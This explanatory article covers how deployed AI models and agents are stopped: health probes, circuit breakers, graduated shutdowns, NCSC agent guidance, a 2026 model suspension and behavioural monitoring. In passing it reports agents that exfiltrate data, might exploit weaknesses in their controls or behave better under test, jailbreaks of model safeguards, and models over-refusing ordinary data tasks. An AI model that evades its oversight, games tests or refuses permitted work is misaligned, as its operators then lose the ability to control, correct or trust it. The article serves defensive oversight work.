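# Stopping a deployed AI model: human triggers, automatic triggers and health checks that judge behaviour

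## What stops a model and what a health check reports

A person or a monitoring program can switch off a deployed AI model. Ordinary online services have depended on automatic stops for years. Software sends a small test to each running copy of a program every few seconds, and if a copy stops answering, the software restarts it or directs users elsewhere. Engineers call this repeated test a health check, or a probe.

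Such a check establishes that a program responds, but the operator of a language model needs to know more than that, because a model can respond promptly, with no error code, and still give dangerous advice or delete files that its user wanted to keep. A behavioural health check, which judges what the model writes or does, would have to catch such faults. Developers will probably build one on top of the existing machinery, so the details of that machinery matter.

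### What there is to stop

The service that users call "the model" has several layers. The bottom layer is the weights, a file of numbers produced by training. A serving program, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights into memory and generates replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each loaded copy is a replica, and a busy service runs many replicas with identical weights. A gateway in front of the replicas checks the caller's access key and passes each request on. *Health Checks*, from the manual for the LiteLLM gateway, describes how several deployments can share one public model name, so two users who ask for the same name may reach different machines.

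In a chat session, the application usually resends the conversation so far with every new message, along with standing instructions that the user never sees. An agent, a model that acts as well as talks, also has a program around it that reads the model's output, carries out the commands in it and feeds back the results. That program holds the tools and the credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

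Different companies often control different layers, so their switches stop different things. The developer trains the model and usually hosts it. The deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, and may control only its own gateway, instructions and agent program. Shutting down one replica leaves the others running. Closing a deployer's gateway cuts off that deployer's users, but the replicas still serve everyone else. Halting the model's output does not recall a command the agent program has already sent, or cancel the access key the program used.

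A stop has three parts, whichever layer it acts on. The detector, which may be a program or a customer who complains, signals that something is wrong. The trigger is the decision to act, which a person or a program can make. The cut-out is the mechanism that then stops the model, or part of what it does, or blocks access to it. People who talk about a "kill switch" usually mean only the cut-out. A company can have an excellent cut-out and still lack an effective stop if nobody is watching overnight or if the engineer who notices the fault has no authority to act.

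### Three probes and what each sets off

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, combines detector, trigger and cut-out in one automatic loop. It packs each program into a container, and one or more containers into a pod. A program called the kubelet runs on every machine and carries out health checks called probes. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds, which differ more in what happens after a failure than in how they test.

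The startup probe tests whether a program has finished starting. Until it succeeds, the kubelet doesn't run the other two probes, so it won't kill a slow-loading program for failing a liveness probe. If the startup probe keeps failing past its limit, the kubelet kills the container and applies its restart policy.

The readiness probe tests whether the program can take requests now, and it runs for as long as the container does. If the probe fails, Kubernetes leaves the program running but removes the pod's address from the list to which it sends traffic. Traffic resumes once the probe succeeds again. NVIDIA's *Health Check Reference*, part of the manual for its Dynamo model-serving software, warns that even a readiness probe tied to the state of the model does not prevent requests over connections that are already open.

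The liveness probe tests whether the program is still working at all, and if the probe fails, the program is restarted. It is typically used to catch a deadlock, in which a program is running but can't make progress. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* explains that many long-running programs end up in broken states that only a restart can fix.

By default, the kubelet runs a probe every 10 seconds, allows 1 second for the reply and acts after 3 failures in a row. If a replica freezes just after passing a liveness probe, the next three probes start 10, 20 and 30 seconds later, and the third times out at about 31 seconds. The third failure comes at about 21 seconds if the replica freezes just before a probe. The kubelet therefore takes roughly 30 seconds to act, but it then gives the container a grace period, also 30 seconds by default, to shut down before forcing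 it to stop. A frozen program can thus remain in place for about a minute. For this reason, operators commonly use the same lightweight test for the readiness and liveness probes and give liveness the higher failure limit, so that the pod stops receiving traffic some time before the kubelet restarts its container.

Health checks are easy to pass. The most familiar kind of probe sends a web request, and any status code from 200 to 399 counts as a success, whatever the reply contains. The kubelet stops reading the reply after 10 kibibytes. A redirect to another host also counts as a success. If the test fails to run properly and returns "Unknown", the kubelet takes no action and tries again later. A container with no probe defined counts as healthy. These rules favour keeping containers running, which is sensible where the main harm is downtime.

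Acting too readily can also do harm. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a badly designed liveness probe can lead to cascading failures. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines these as failures that grow through positive feedback. One overloaded replica fails, its load falls on the rest, and they become more likely to fail in turn. Suppose ten replicas are each working at 85 per cent of capacity, and the kubelet restarts two that really are slow to answer a probe. The remaining eight must then carry eight and a half replicas' worth of work, so they all become slow too.

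Lumigo's summary of Amazon's guidance on health checks describes one defence. When no server reports healthy, Amazon's load balancers "fail open", meaning they keep sending traffic as if the check had not failed. But a real fleet-wide failure looks just like a false alarm from something all the servers depend on. Failing open would be the wrong response to a behavioural fault in a model, because every replica runs the same weights and a real fault would show up in all of them at once.

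Models also take much longer to restart than ordinary programs, so their operators allow more time in the health check settings. llm-d's *vLLM Model-Aware Readiness Probes*, a guide from an open-source project for serving models on Kubernetes, suggests values for these settings. NVIDIA's *Customize Health Probes* lists the values that Dynamo applies to its workers, the processes that run the model.

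| Probe | Interval | Failures in a row | Interval × failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes default | 10 s | 3 | 30 s |
| llm-d, startup | 30 s | 60 | 30 min |
| llm-d, readiness | 5 s | 3 | 15 s |
| llm-d, liveness | 10 s | 3 | 30 s |
| NVIDIA Dynamo, startup | 10 s | 720 | 2 h |
| NVIDIA Dynamo, readiness | 10 s | 60 | 10 min |
| NVIDIA Dynamo, liveness | 5 s | 1 | 5 s |

By default, Dynamo restarts a worker after a single failed liveness check, and the worker is allowed up to two hours to come back. The check waits 30 seconds for an answer, which makes a needless restart less likely. Adding a check that is more prone to false alarms to the same mechanism would cause more needless restarts, each of which could take a worker out of service for up to two hours.

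### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker sits in the path of real requests and counts how many fail, whereas a probe sends its own tests. Michael Nygard popularised circuit breakers in his book *Release It*. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, explains them briefly with working code.

The names of a circuit breaker's states come from electrical wiring and seem backwards to newcomers. While the breaker is closed, requests reach the protected service and the breaker counts failures, typically timeouts and connection errors. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens, and every further request immediately gets an error without reaching the service. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

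With the typical settings Microsoft (2025) gives for its programming tools, a breaker of this kind opens when 10 per cent of requests fail within 30 seconds, provided there were at least 100 requests, and moves to half-open after 5 seconds. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* also recommends a manual override where recovery times vary widely, so that an administrator can close the breaker or force it open. Polly, a software library of ready-made breakers, has a fourth state, "isolated", in which the breaker blocks all requests until somebody closes it by hand.

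In one respect, the breaker is closer than the probes to what a behavioural stop needs, because it works on live traffic and the tools Microsoft describes let the programmer define which results count as failures. In principle, these could include unacceptable replies.

The half-open state works badly for models, though, because it relies on somebody having repaired the fault in the meantime. Microsoft notes that recovery depends on outside work, such as replacing a component or mending a network connection. A model still has the same weights five seconds after it misbehaves, and the trial requests come from real users. The trial would also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one reply in a thousand, ten trial requests will all look fine about 99 times in 100, and the breaker will close even though nobody has fixed the model. The isolated state is the better pattern for a misbehaving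 model.

### How far model-serving software has gone

A plain web check is not enough for a model server. vLLM's health endpoint returns success as soon as the server process is running, even if no model has loaded. llm-d therefore points the startup and readiness probes at a different endpoint, which lists the available models and succeeds only once loading is complete.

In *Kubernetes Says Ready. Your LLM Still Isn't*, Khan (2026) replaced pods running two small Llama models on two machines, ten times for each combination, and timed the recovery. With a readiness condition that did not involve the model, Kubernetes reported the pod ready in about two seconds or less on average. The first completed answer came between 3.8 and 14.3 seconds after that. These were small models on ordinary processors, and Khan does not present the timings as typical of production systems. His argument, which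 does not depend on long delays, is that readiness is a contract between the workload and Kubernetes that covers only what the probe tests. He proposes a probe that sends the word "ping" and passes if the model finishes its answer, regardless of the answer's content.

Gateways and other serving programs offer checks of similar depth. LiteLLM's two endpoints for Kubernetes do not call any model. A separate LiteLLM check sends each deployment the prompt "test from litellm", allows a reply of up to 16 tokens by default and lists the deployment as healthy if the call succeeds. SGLang has an endpoint that tests the server by generating one token.

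Dynamo's version, which it calls a canary check, is the most carefully documented. NVIDIA's *Health Checks* says that once a worker has been idle for 10 seconds, Dynamo sends it a request for a single token and waits up to 3 seconds for the answer, which typically takes less than a tenth of a second. According to NVIDIA's *Observability Architecture*, Dynamo marks the worker ready if the first response arrives without an error. It marks the worker not ready if the request fails outright, the reply is empty, the first response contains an error or no response arrives in time. Ordinary traffic resets the timer, so Dynamo never tests a busy worker, on the reasoning that replies to users already show the engine is making progress. In an earlier edition of the manual, the check was on for every Kubernetes installation. In the newer one, it is off until the operator turns it on.

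This is a good design for testing the machinery. The request takes the same route as a user's, exercises the whole system and uses almost no compute. Because any token counts as a pass, the check proves that the model can generate output but doesn't test what that output says.

NVIDIA acknowledges this limit for workers that produce images, sound and video. A successful canary means that one request finished with some output and no reported error, not that the output is semantically correct or even that a player could decode the file. On many Dynamo workers, operators can replace the standard request with their own, so sending a test prompt, a fixed question whose answer would show whether the model still behaves, takes one line of configuration. But Dynamo would still pass any reply that arrived without an error, so a check on behaviour would also need a grader, a program that reads the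 reply and labels it acceptable or unacceptable. The rule about idle workers would have to be dropped too, because the model with the most users is the one whose behaviour matters most.

### Why a restart does not cure bad behaviour

If an operator sets up a grader as a liveness probe and it correctly reports that the model has begun to give dangerous answers, the kubelet restarts the container. The Kubernetes tutorial shows how a failure can recur after a restart. Its sample container creates a file on starting and deletes it 30 seconds later, while a probe tries to read the file every 5 seconds. In the printed log, the kubelet kills the container about 43 seconds after it started and replaces it with a new one. The new container runs the same command, so it will also pass its probes for 30 seconds and then fail.

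Restarting a model would not fix a behavioural fault, even temporarily, because the restarted program loads the same weights and receives the same standing instructions. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* describes how Amazon's cloud can automatically replace machines that fail their checks, but this would not help either, because the new machine would load the same weights.

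Features that hide failures from users can make things worse when the fault is in the model's behaviour. According to NVIDIA, a Dynamo worker in trouble shuts down cleanly and exits with an error code so that Kubernetes restarts its pod. Meanwhile, Dynamo can move requests in progress to another worker. This is what a customer wants when a processor breaks, but if the model is misbehaving, it passes the conversation to an identical copy.

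Restarting a replica fixes strange output caused by corruption of its in-memory copy of the weights, because the restart loads a fresh copy. llm-d lists a corrupted model among the common causes of failed probes. When this is the problem, one replica misbehaves while others given the same requests do not. If all the replicas misbehave, the cause is probably something they share: the weights, the instructions, or material that the model reads while it works. Somebody then has to change whatever is at fault, often by a rollback, which replaces the running version of the model or its instructions with an earlier one.

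A rollback can be quick. SGLang can load new weights from disk without restarting the server, provided that the two models have the same architecture and size. A model's behaviour can therefore change suddenly while the server stays up and every conventional probe keeps passing. SGLang has a field for the version of the weights, and a behavioural check would need to record that version with its verdict, or nobody could later tell which model it had tested.

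A rollback also takes more judgement than a restart. Somebody must decide which earlier version to bring back, whether it was really better, and what users should get in the meantime. The model, or the part of it that went wrong, has to stay off until those decisions are made, so the liveness probe's loop of failing, restarting and resuming is unsuitable. Whoever designs the alternative must decide whether a person, a program, or either may trigger the stop, and whether that trigger should depend on a health check at all, since the check can be wrong or return no result. They also need a check that can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, which none of the probes described here is designed to do.

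## How much to switch off

An operator who decides to stop a misbehaving model must also decide how much of it to stop. Switching off too little leaves the fault in place, but switching off too much takes a working service away from people who had nothing to do with the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes five categories of measures: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. A developer can combine these measures, and either a person or a program can apply them.

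O'Brien and colleagues want measures short of full withdrawal because customers come to depend on a model. Withdrawing it can break products built on it, send customers to a competitor and, in some industries, cause deaths. A developer that can only withdraw the whole model therefore has strong reasons to delay. O'Brien and colleagues hope a developer with more targeted options will be more willing to act as a precaution.

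### From one action to the whole model

The stops below are listed roughly from smallest to largest, though suspending a company's biggest customer may affect more people than disabling a tool that hardly anyone uses.

| Stop | What it prevents | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | One reply or command | The session, in which the user or model can try again |
| End one session | Further replies in that conversation | Commands already sent, and the user's ability to start a new session |
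| Suspend an account or pattern of use | Requests from that user or of that kind | The user's other accounts, and any credentials the agent still holds |
| Disable a tool or capability | New uses of that tool | Jobs the tool has already started, and other tools with the same effect |
| Slow the service | Some of the harm in each hour | The fault itself |
| Roll back to an earlier version | New replies from the faulty version | Conversations that contain its output, and copies hosted elsewhere |
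| Withdraw the model | All access through the developer | Deployers' agent programs, live credentials, scheduled jobs and outside copies of the weights |

None of these ways of stopping a model undoes what has already happened. At AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but stopping the agent could not have recovered data that had left.

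Disabling a tool works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. An agent that loses its file-deletion tool can still delete files if it has a command line.

Slowing the service reduces the number of errors per hour but not the proportion of requests that go wrong. If an agent handles 600 requests an hour and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, a cap of 60 an hour cuts the errors from six an hour to about one every 100 minutes. This gives people time to review the agent's work, but it's a poor response when a single error could be disastrous. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical case where a limit makes sense. A company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour, and some customers use the extra capacity to run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores a limit for everyone except the safety-critical customers, such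 as emergency services, that it had already put on an exempt list.

After a rollback, the earlier version still receives everything the faulty one wrote in an open conversation, including any false promise to the user, because the application resends the conversation so far. The operator may therefore have to end open sessions too. The earlier version may also have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions along with the current one.

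The proposals describe four forms of shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its data, and forbidding redeployment until an independent review approves it. A developer can't do any of this to a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine, so the proposals cover only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the users, controls access. They describe such restrictions as largely unenforceable for openly released weights.

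A narrower stop can be available but unsafe. In another invented case, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a second company's filters. The second company's model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. That company considers keeping trusted customers connected but decides to cut everyone off, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into the trusted accounts.

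Companies have since built many of the parts that such stops need. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen had commercial building blocks in production at a major provider. The rating does not measure whether those building blocks withstand attack, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) removes the controls inside the model, though controls on the platform around it can survive. These limits are serious for a regulator facing an uncooperative company but matter less to an operator that wants to stop its own model.

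Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already routinely blocks single requests while the rest of the service keeps running. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how it uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during an interaction. If a classifier blocks a request to the Fable 5 model, the user gets a notice and the request goes to another model, Opus 4.8.

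### Cutting an agent's connections

An agent is harder to stop than a chatbot, because its program may run on the deployer's machine while the model runs on the developer's. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on this after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised or intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August and says formal guidance will eventually replace it.

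The main requirement of the NCSC's interim guidance is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. An organisation should also have controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communications with the model.

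Cutting off the model stops the agent program from getting new decisions, but a script that it started a minute ago keeps running. Cutting the network prevents that script from reaching other systems, but the script can still change files on its own machine, and an outside service that has already accepted a job will carry on with it. Neither cut cancels the agent's credentials, so a second copy of the agent, or a thief, could go on using the same access key from somewhere else.

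The NCSC therefore counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. It recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, so that any the operator forgets to cancel will soon expire. It also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request without showing it to the agent. The operator can then shut down the proxy, leaving the agent with no key to use.

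How much a network cut achieves depends on what the agent could reach before it. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet, and at level 2 only an approved list of destinations. At level 3, it can reach only the service that runs its model, so cutting the network also cuts it off from the model. Level 4 allows no outside access, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment that limits what the agent can touch. This is the safest level in normal use, but a network cut achieves nothing there because the agent can still reach its model inside the sandbox. The operator needs another switch that stops the agent program or the model inside the sandbox.

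The NCSC also recommends that people building these systems keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible, and give every agent its own identity. These measures allow smaller stops. If ten agents share one account, the operator can't cancel the faulty one's access without stopping the other nine. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around it, which is a good reason to put the switch somewhere the agent can't reach.

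### Stopping halfway through a task

Machine builders have long had to deal with stops that leave jobs half finished. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts, which then come to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1.

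Suppose an agent is giving a customer a refund. It tells a payment company to send the money, records the refund in the shop's order system, and then writes to the customer. A category 0 stop would kill the agent's program and cut its connections at once. If that happens just after the payment request, the customer gets the money but the order system shows no refund, and the next person or agent to look at the order may well refund it again. An immediate stop is still right if the agent's next action could do more harm than leaving the task unfinished, as when it is copying customer records to an unknown address.

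In a category 1 stop, the program would take no new tasks, finish recording any refund it had already requested, and then lose its credentials and connections. Ordinary code should carry out these steps, because asking the model to do it would let the component under suspicion keep acting. The steps also need a time limit, like the grace period in Kubernetes, after which the stop becomes immediate.

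A category 2 stop would pause the agent and keep its session, connections and credentials. This suits an agent that is waiting for a person to approve a large refund, because it can resume where it stopped. It's a poor response to a fault, because the credentials still work and one mistaken command could restart the agent.

Removing power from a machine's motors takes away its main means of doing anything further, but an agent may already have started other systems that can keep running after it stops. Even a well-planned category 1 stop covers only the actions that the agent program tracks, so somebody still has to look for the rest.

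### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer because it couldn't tell which customers it had to exclude. It had released both three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

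Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls against both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

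The cut took hours to reach at least one user. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The last successful reply came just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and the first failure at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The log covers one user's access by one route and can't show how much of the delay came from deciding what to do and how much from doing it.

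By Anthropic's account, the order covered more than the concern behind it, and the shutdown went further than the order required. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

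Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials could reasonably have worried about what else a bypass might let a model that shares its foundations with Mythos 5 do. But the error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, which, if Anthropic's tests are right, could also do what had prompted the order.

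Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, the government approved its return for some users, reported by Fortune (2026) to be a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In its letter of that date, the Commerce Department mentioned no change for Fable 5. The difference was probably due largely to the users, since a few known organisations are far easier to approve than the general public. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended this kind of allowlist, a list of chosen users who can keep access when everyone else loses it.

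The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as quickly as possible. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which was a much narrower way to stop the original problem. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but a user whose request is flagged loses one answer from Fable 5, not access to the whole model. Anthropic did not have this option on the night of the order and took about two weeks to develop it with the government.

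*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Checking everyone would be intrusive and expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A company could instead verify only the customers who most need uninterrupted access. It would have to do either check in advance, because an operator in a hurry can separate users only by information it already holds.

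### A refund agent and its fallbacks

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to £100 without approval. How much of the agent the shop should switch off depends on what has gone wrong.

| Fault | Smallest sufficient stop | Fallback | What staff must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts one refund of £400 | Block that refund | A staff member decides | Whether earlier refunds broke the limit |
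| A customer tricks the agent into refunding an order that never existed | End the session and suspend refunds to that account | Staff handle that customer | Refunds already on their way, and other accounts that used the same trick |
| The agent pays twice when the payment company is slow to reply | Disable the refund tool for everyone | The agent answers questions and passes refund requests to staff | Every recent refund, against the payment company's records |
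| New instructions make the agent misstate the refund policy | Roll back the instructions and end open sessions | The agent runs on the earlier instructions | Promises it made to customers under the wrong policy |
| The agent copies customer records to an outside address | Cut its network and model link, and cancel its credentials | Staff and a simple web form | What left, where it went, and any jobs or keys still active |

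The stop in each row assumes that the shop has correctly identified the cause. If staff see duplicate refunds and don't yet know why, they should disable the refund tool first and narrow the stop later. Customers can still ask about delivery in the meantime. The stop in the last row should be immediate, even if it leaves some refunds half-finished, because every further second may expose more records.

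A fallback has to handle the workload it takes over. If the agent normally handles 500 refund requests a day and the staff can handle 100, the queue grows by 400 a day. The shop might do better to accept requests through a form and promise an answer within a week than to let customers expect a quick reply. It should also check that the fallback doesn't have the same fault. Switching to another model won't prevent double payments if the error is in the refund tool.

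The shop needs a separate plan for when the developer withdraws the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers define fallbacks with their customers in advance. Without such an arrangement, the shop may get only an error. The message in Willison's log named a replacement model, but the request failed, so software that relied on Fable 5 would have had to switch models itself. The shop should test the replacement with its own instructions and tools before it has to switch.

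Staff need to check unfinished refunds by hand whichever fallback is in use. They should start from the payment company's records rather than the agent's transcript, since the agent may have reported making a payment that failed or missed one that went through. It also helps to follow the NCSC's advice, reported by Turner, to keep network and access logs as well as the agent's own transcripts, and to protect them from alteration.

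Staff can then compare the payments with the shop's order system. If a refund was paid but the order doesn't show it, they correct the order. If the agent promised a refund but never requested it, they decide whether to pay. If the payment company still lists a request as pending, they wait for the outcome or cancel it, because sending it again could pay the customer twice. The refund tool should stay off until they have finished, or the agent may resume with the same incomplete records and repeat refunds.

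## Building a health check for behaviour

A refund agent that pays customers twice will still pass every conventional health check, so the shop needs to check what the agent does if it wants to catch the fault early. Someone has to write down what counts as acceptable behaviour, choose signals that would reveal a departure from it, and decide what each signal triggers. An ordinary set of checks can miss a lot, as a large developer found in 2025.

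### A service that was up while its answers got worse

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. These servers still returned answers, but the answers were worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose first message went to a wrong server usually stayed on it, so some people got worse answers for a long time while others noticed nothing.

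Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration on one type of processor occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The bug's behaviour changed with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

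Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released new versions to a small "canary" group first. These checks did not reveal the problems users were complaining about. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Complaints began in early August but looked like the usual variation in feedback, and when they jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status record, announces that the company had found the root causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

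Afterwards, Anthropic wrote evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The last change is probably the most important, because the routing error existed only in production and a test on a separate copy of the model could not have found it.

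Users complained again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the problems to three changes that affected its programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model directly, was unaffected. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity. The code instead deleted it on every later turn until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction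 on 20 April.

A test prompt sent straight to the API would have missed all three faults, because they were in the program around the model. A behavioural check therefore has to go through the same program, instructions and servers as a customer's request.

### Writing statements that a grader can decide

The shop needs statements narrow enough to be true or false of a particular conversation. "The agent should be helpful and honest" is a reasonable aim but too broad to use as a test, because two graders could read the same reply and disagree. Each narrow statement should have an owner, who answers questions about it and approves changes, and a severity, which determines the response to a breach.

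| Statement | How to decide it | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no refund above £100 without staff approval | Compare payment records with approvals | Severe | Head of finance |
| The agent sends no customer records outside the shop's systems | Read the network log | Severe | Head of security |
| The agent looks up the order before promising a refund | Check the order of entries in the tool log | Ordinary | Customer service manager |
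| The agent states the refund policy correctly | A grader compares the reply with the policy | Ordinary | Customer service manager |
| The agent passes the conversation to staff when a customer asks | A grader reads the conversation | Ordinary | Customer service manager |

Ordinary code can check whether the first three statements are true, and it's better to use code where possible because a grading model makes mistakes. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a testing system for customer-service agents with a useful rule of this kind. Its grader may accept that the agent used a tool only if the tool's name appears in the log. A reply that implies the agent looked something up isn't enough. The grader gives a separate verdict and reason for each criterion, and a test passes only if every criterion does.

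Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call a set of such requirements a production contract. They group tests by risk and give each group its own threshold. Their example for a programming assistant requires a pass rate above 95 per cent on complex database code, correct formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. A single average across all tests could hide a serious failure. An assistant that passed all 95 formatting tests and failed all 5 security tests would still score 95 per cent overall.

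The severities need similar care. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, separate failures that can sensibly be given a price from those that can't. If one refund in 500 goes to the wrong order, at an average cost of £40, the fault costs the shop 8p per refund, which it can weigh against the cost of more checking. For a leak of sensitive records, the shop instead sets a maximum tolerable probability, and no saving elsewhere makes up for exceeding it. Abbas and colleagues also recommend separating the writing of text from the authority to act. For example, an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund while a separate check approves the payment.

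### Who decides what is acceptable

Chishti and colleagues give this job to the deployer, because a developer's general benchmarks can't anticipate that one customer's software will break if a model adds a friendly sentence before its data. In their small trial, done by hand with 25 prompts, one task had missing data. Claude Haiku 3.5 still produced the requested JSON, a structured format that other programs read, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. The developer might reasonably see more caution as an improvement, while a deployer that depended on the old behaviour would see a fault.

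Developers and users can also disagree. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users thought the tool had become less intelligent. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some suspected the company of trying to save money. Anthropic's measurement may well have been right, but the company misjudged how much quality its customers would give up for speed.

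Users' approval isn't enough to show that a model is behaving well either. People may like replies that are bad for them, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The person harmed may also not be the user, as when an agent leaks another customer's records.

A workable division is for the developer to set a minimum that no deployer may lower, covering severe harms such as help with weapons. The deployer adds rules for its own task and may be stricter. Users can report a fault or challenge a rule, and the owner of the relevant statement has to answer them, but a poor rating alone is not a breach. This division leaves some disputes unresolved. If the developer's minimum causes a new version to refuse legitimate requests, the deployer can only change supplier or return to an older version, if the developer still offers one.

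### The signals and what they miss

No single signal covers both a sudden data leak and a slow decline in answer quality. The table compares the main signals. The delays are typical ranges rather than measurements and depend on how the operator runs each check.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Minutes to a day | Model and grader calls for every run | Situations that somebody thought to write down | Unforeseen faults, and a model that behaves better under test |
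| Graded sample of live traffic | Minutes to hours | One or more grader calls per conversation | Whatever users really do, in proportion to the sample | Rare faults, and conversations that privacy rules exclude |
| Classifier on every request and reply | Less than a second to a few seconds | From almost nothing to as much as the model itself | All traffic, for the harms it has learned to recognise | New kinds of fault, and disguised attacks |
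| Action log | Immediate | Very low | Every action that passes through a logged tool | Harmful words, and permitted actions that are wrong |
| User reports | Hours to weeks | Staff time | Anything a user can notice | Harm that users can't see or don't mind |

#### Test prompts

A test prompt has a known right answer and can run even when no one is using the service. One run proves little, though, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a fault shows up in one answer out of 20, a single run has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, five runs have about a 23 per cent chance, and about 60 runs have a 95 per cent chance.

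*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running each prompt many times and comparing the whole spread of answers with an earlier baseline. Suppose a test customer asks for a refund ten days too late. In 200 runs, the approved version of the agent refuses 190 times, passes the case to staff 8 times and pays twice. A new version refuses 176 times, passes the case to staff 8 times and pays 16 times. Wrong payments have risen from 1 to 8 per cent of runs. If each one costs £40, the expected loss per request of this kind has risen from 40p to £3.20.

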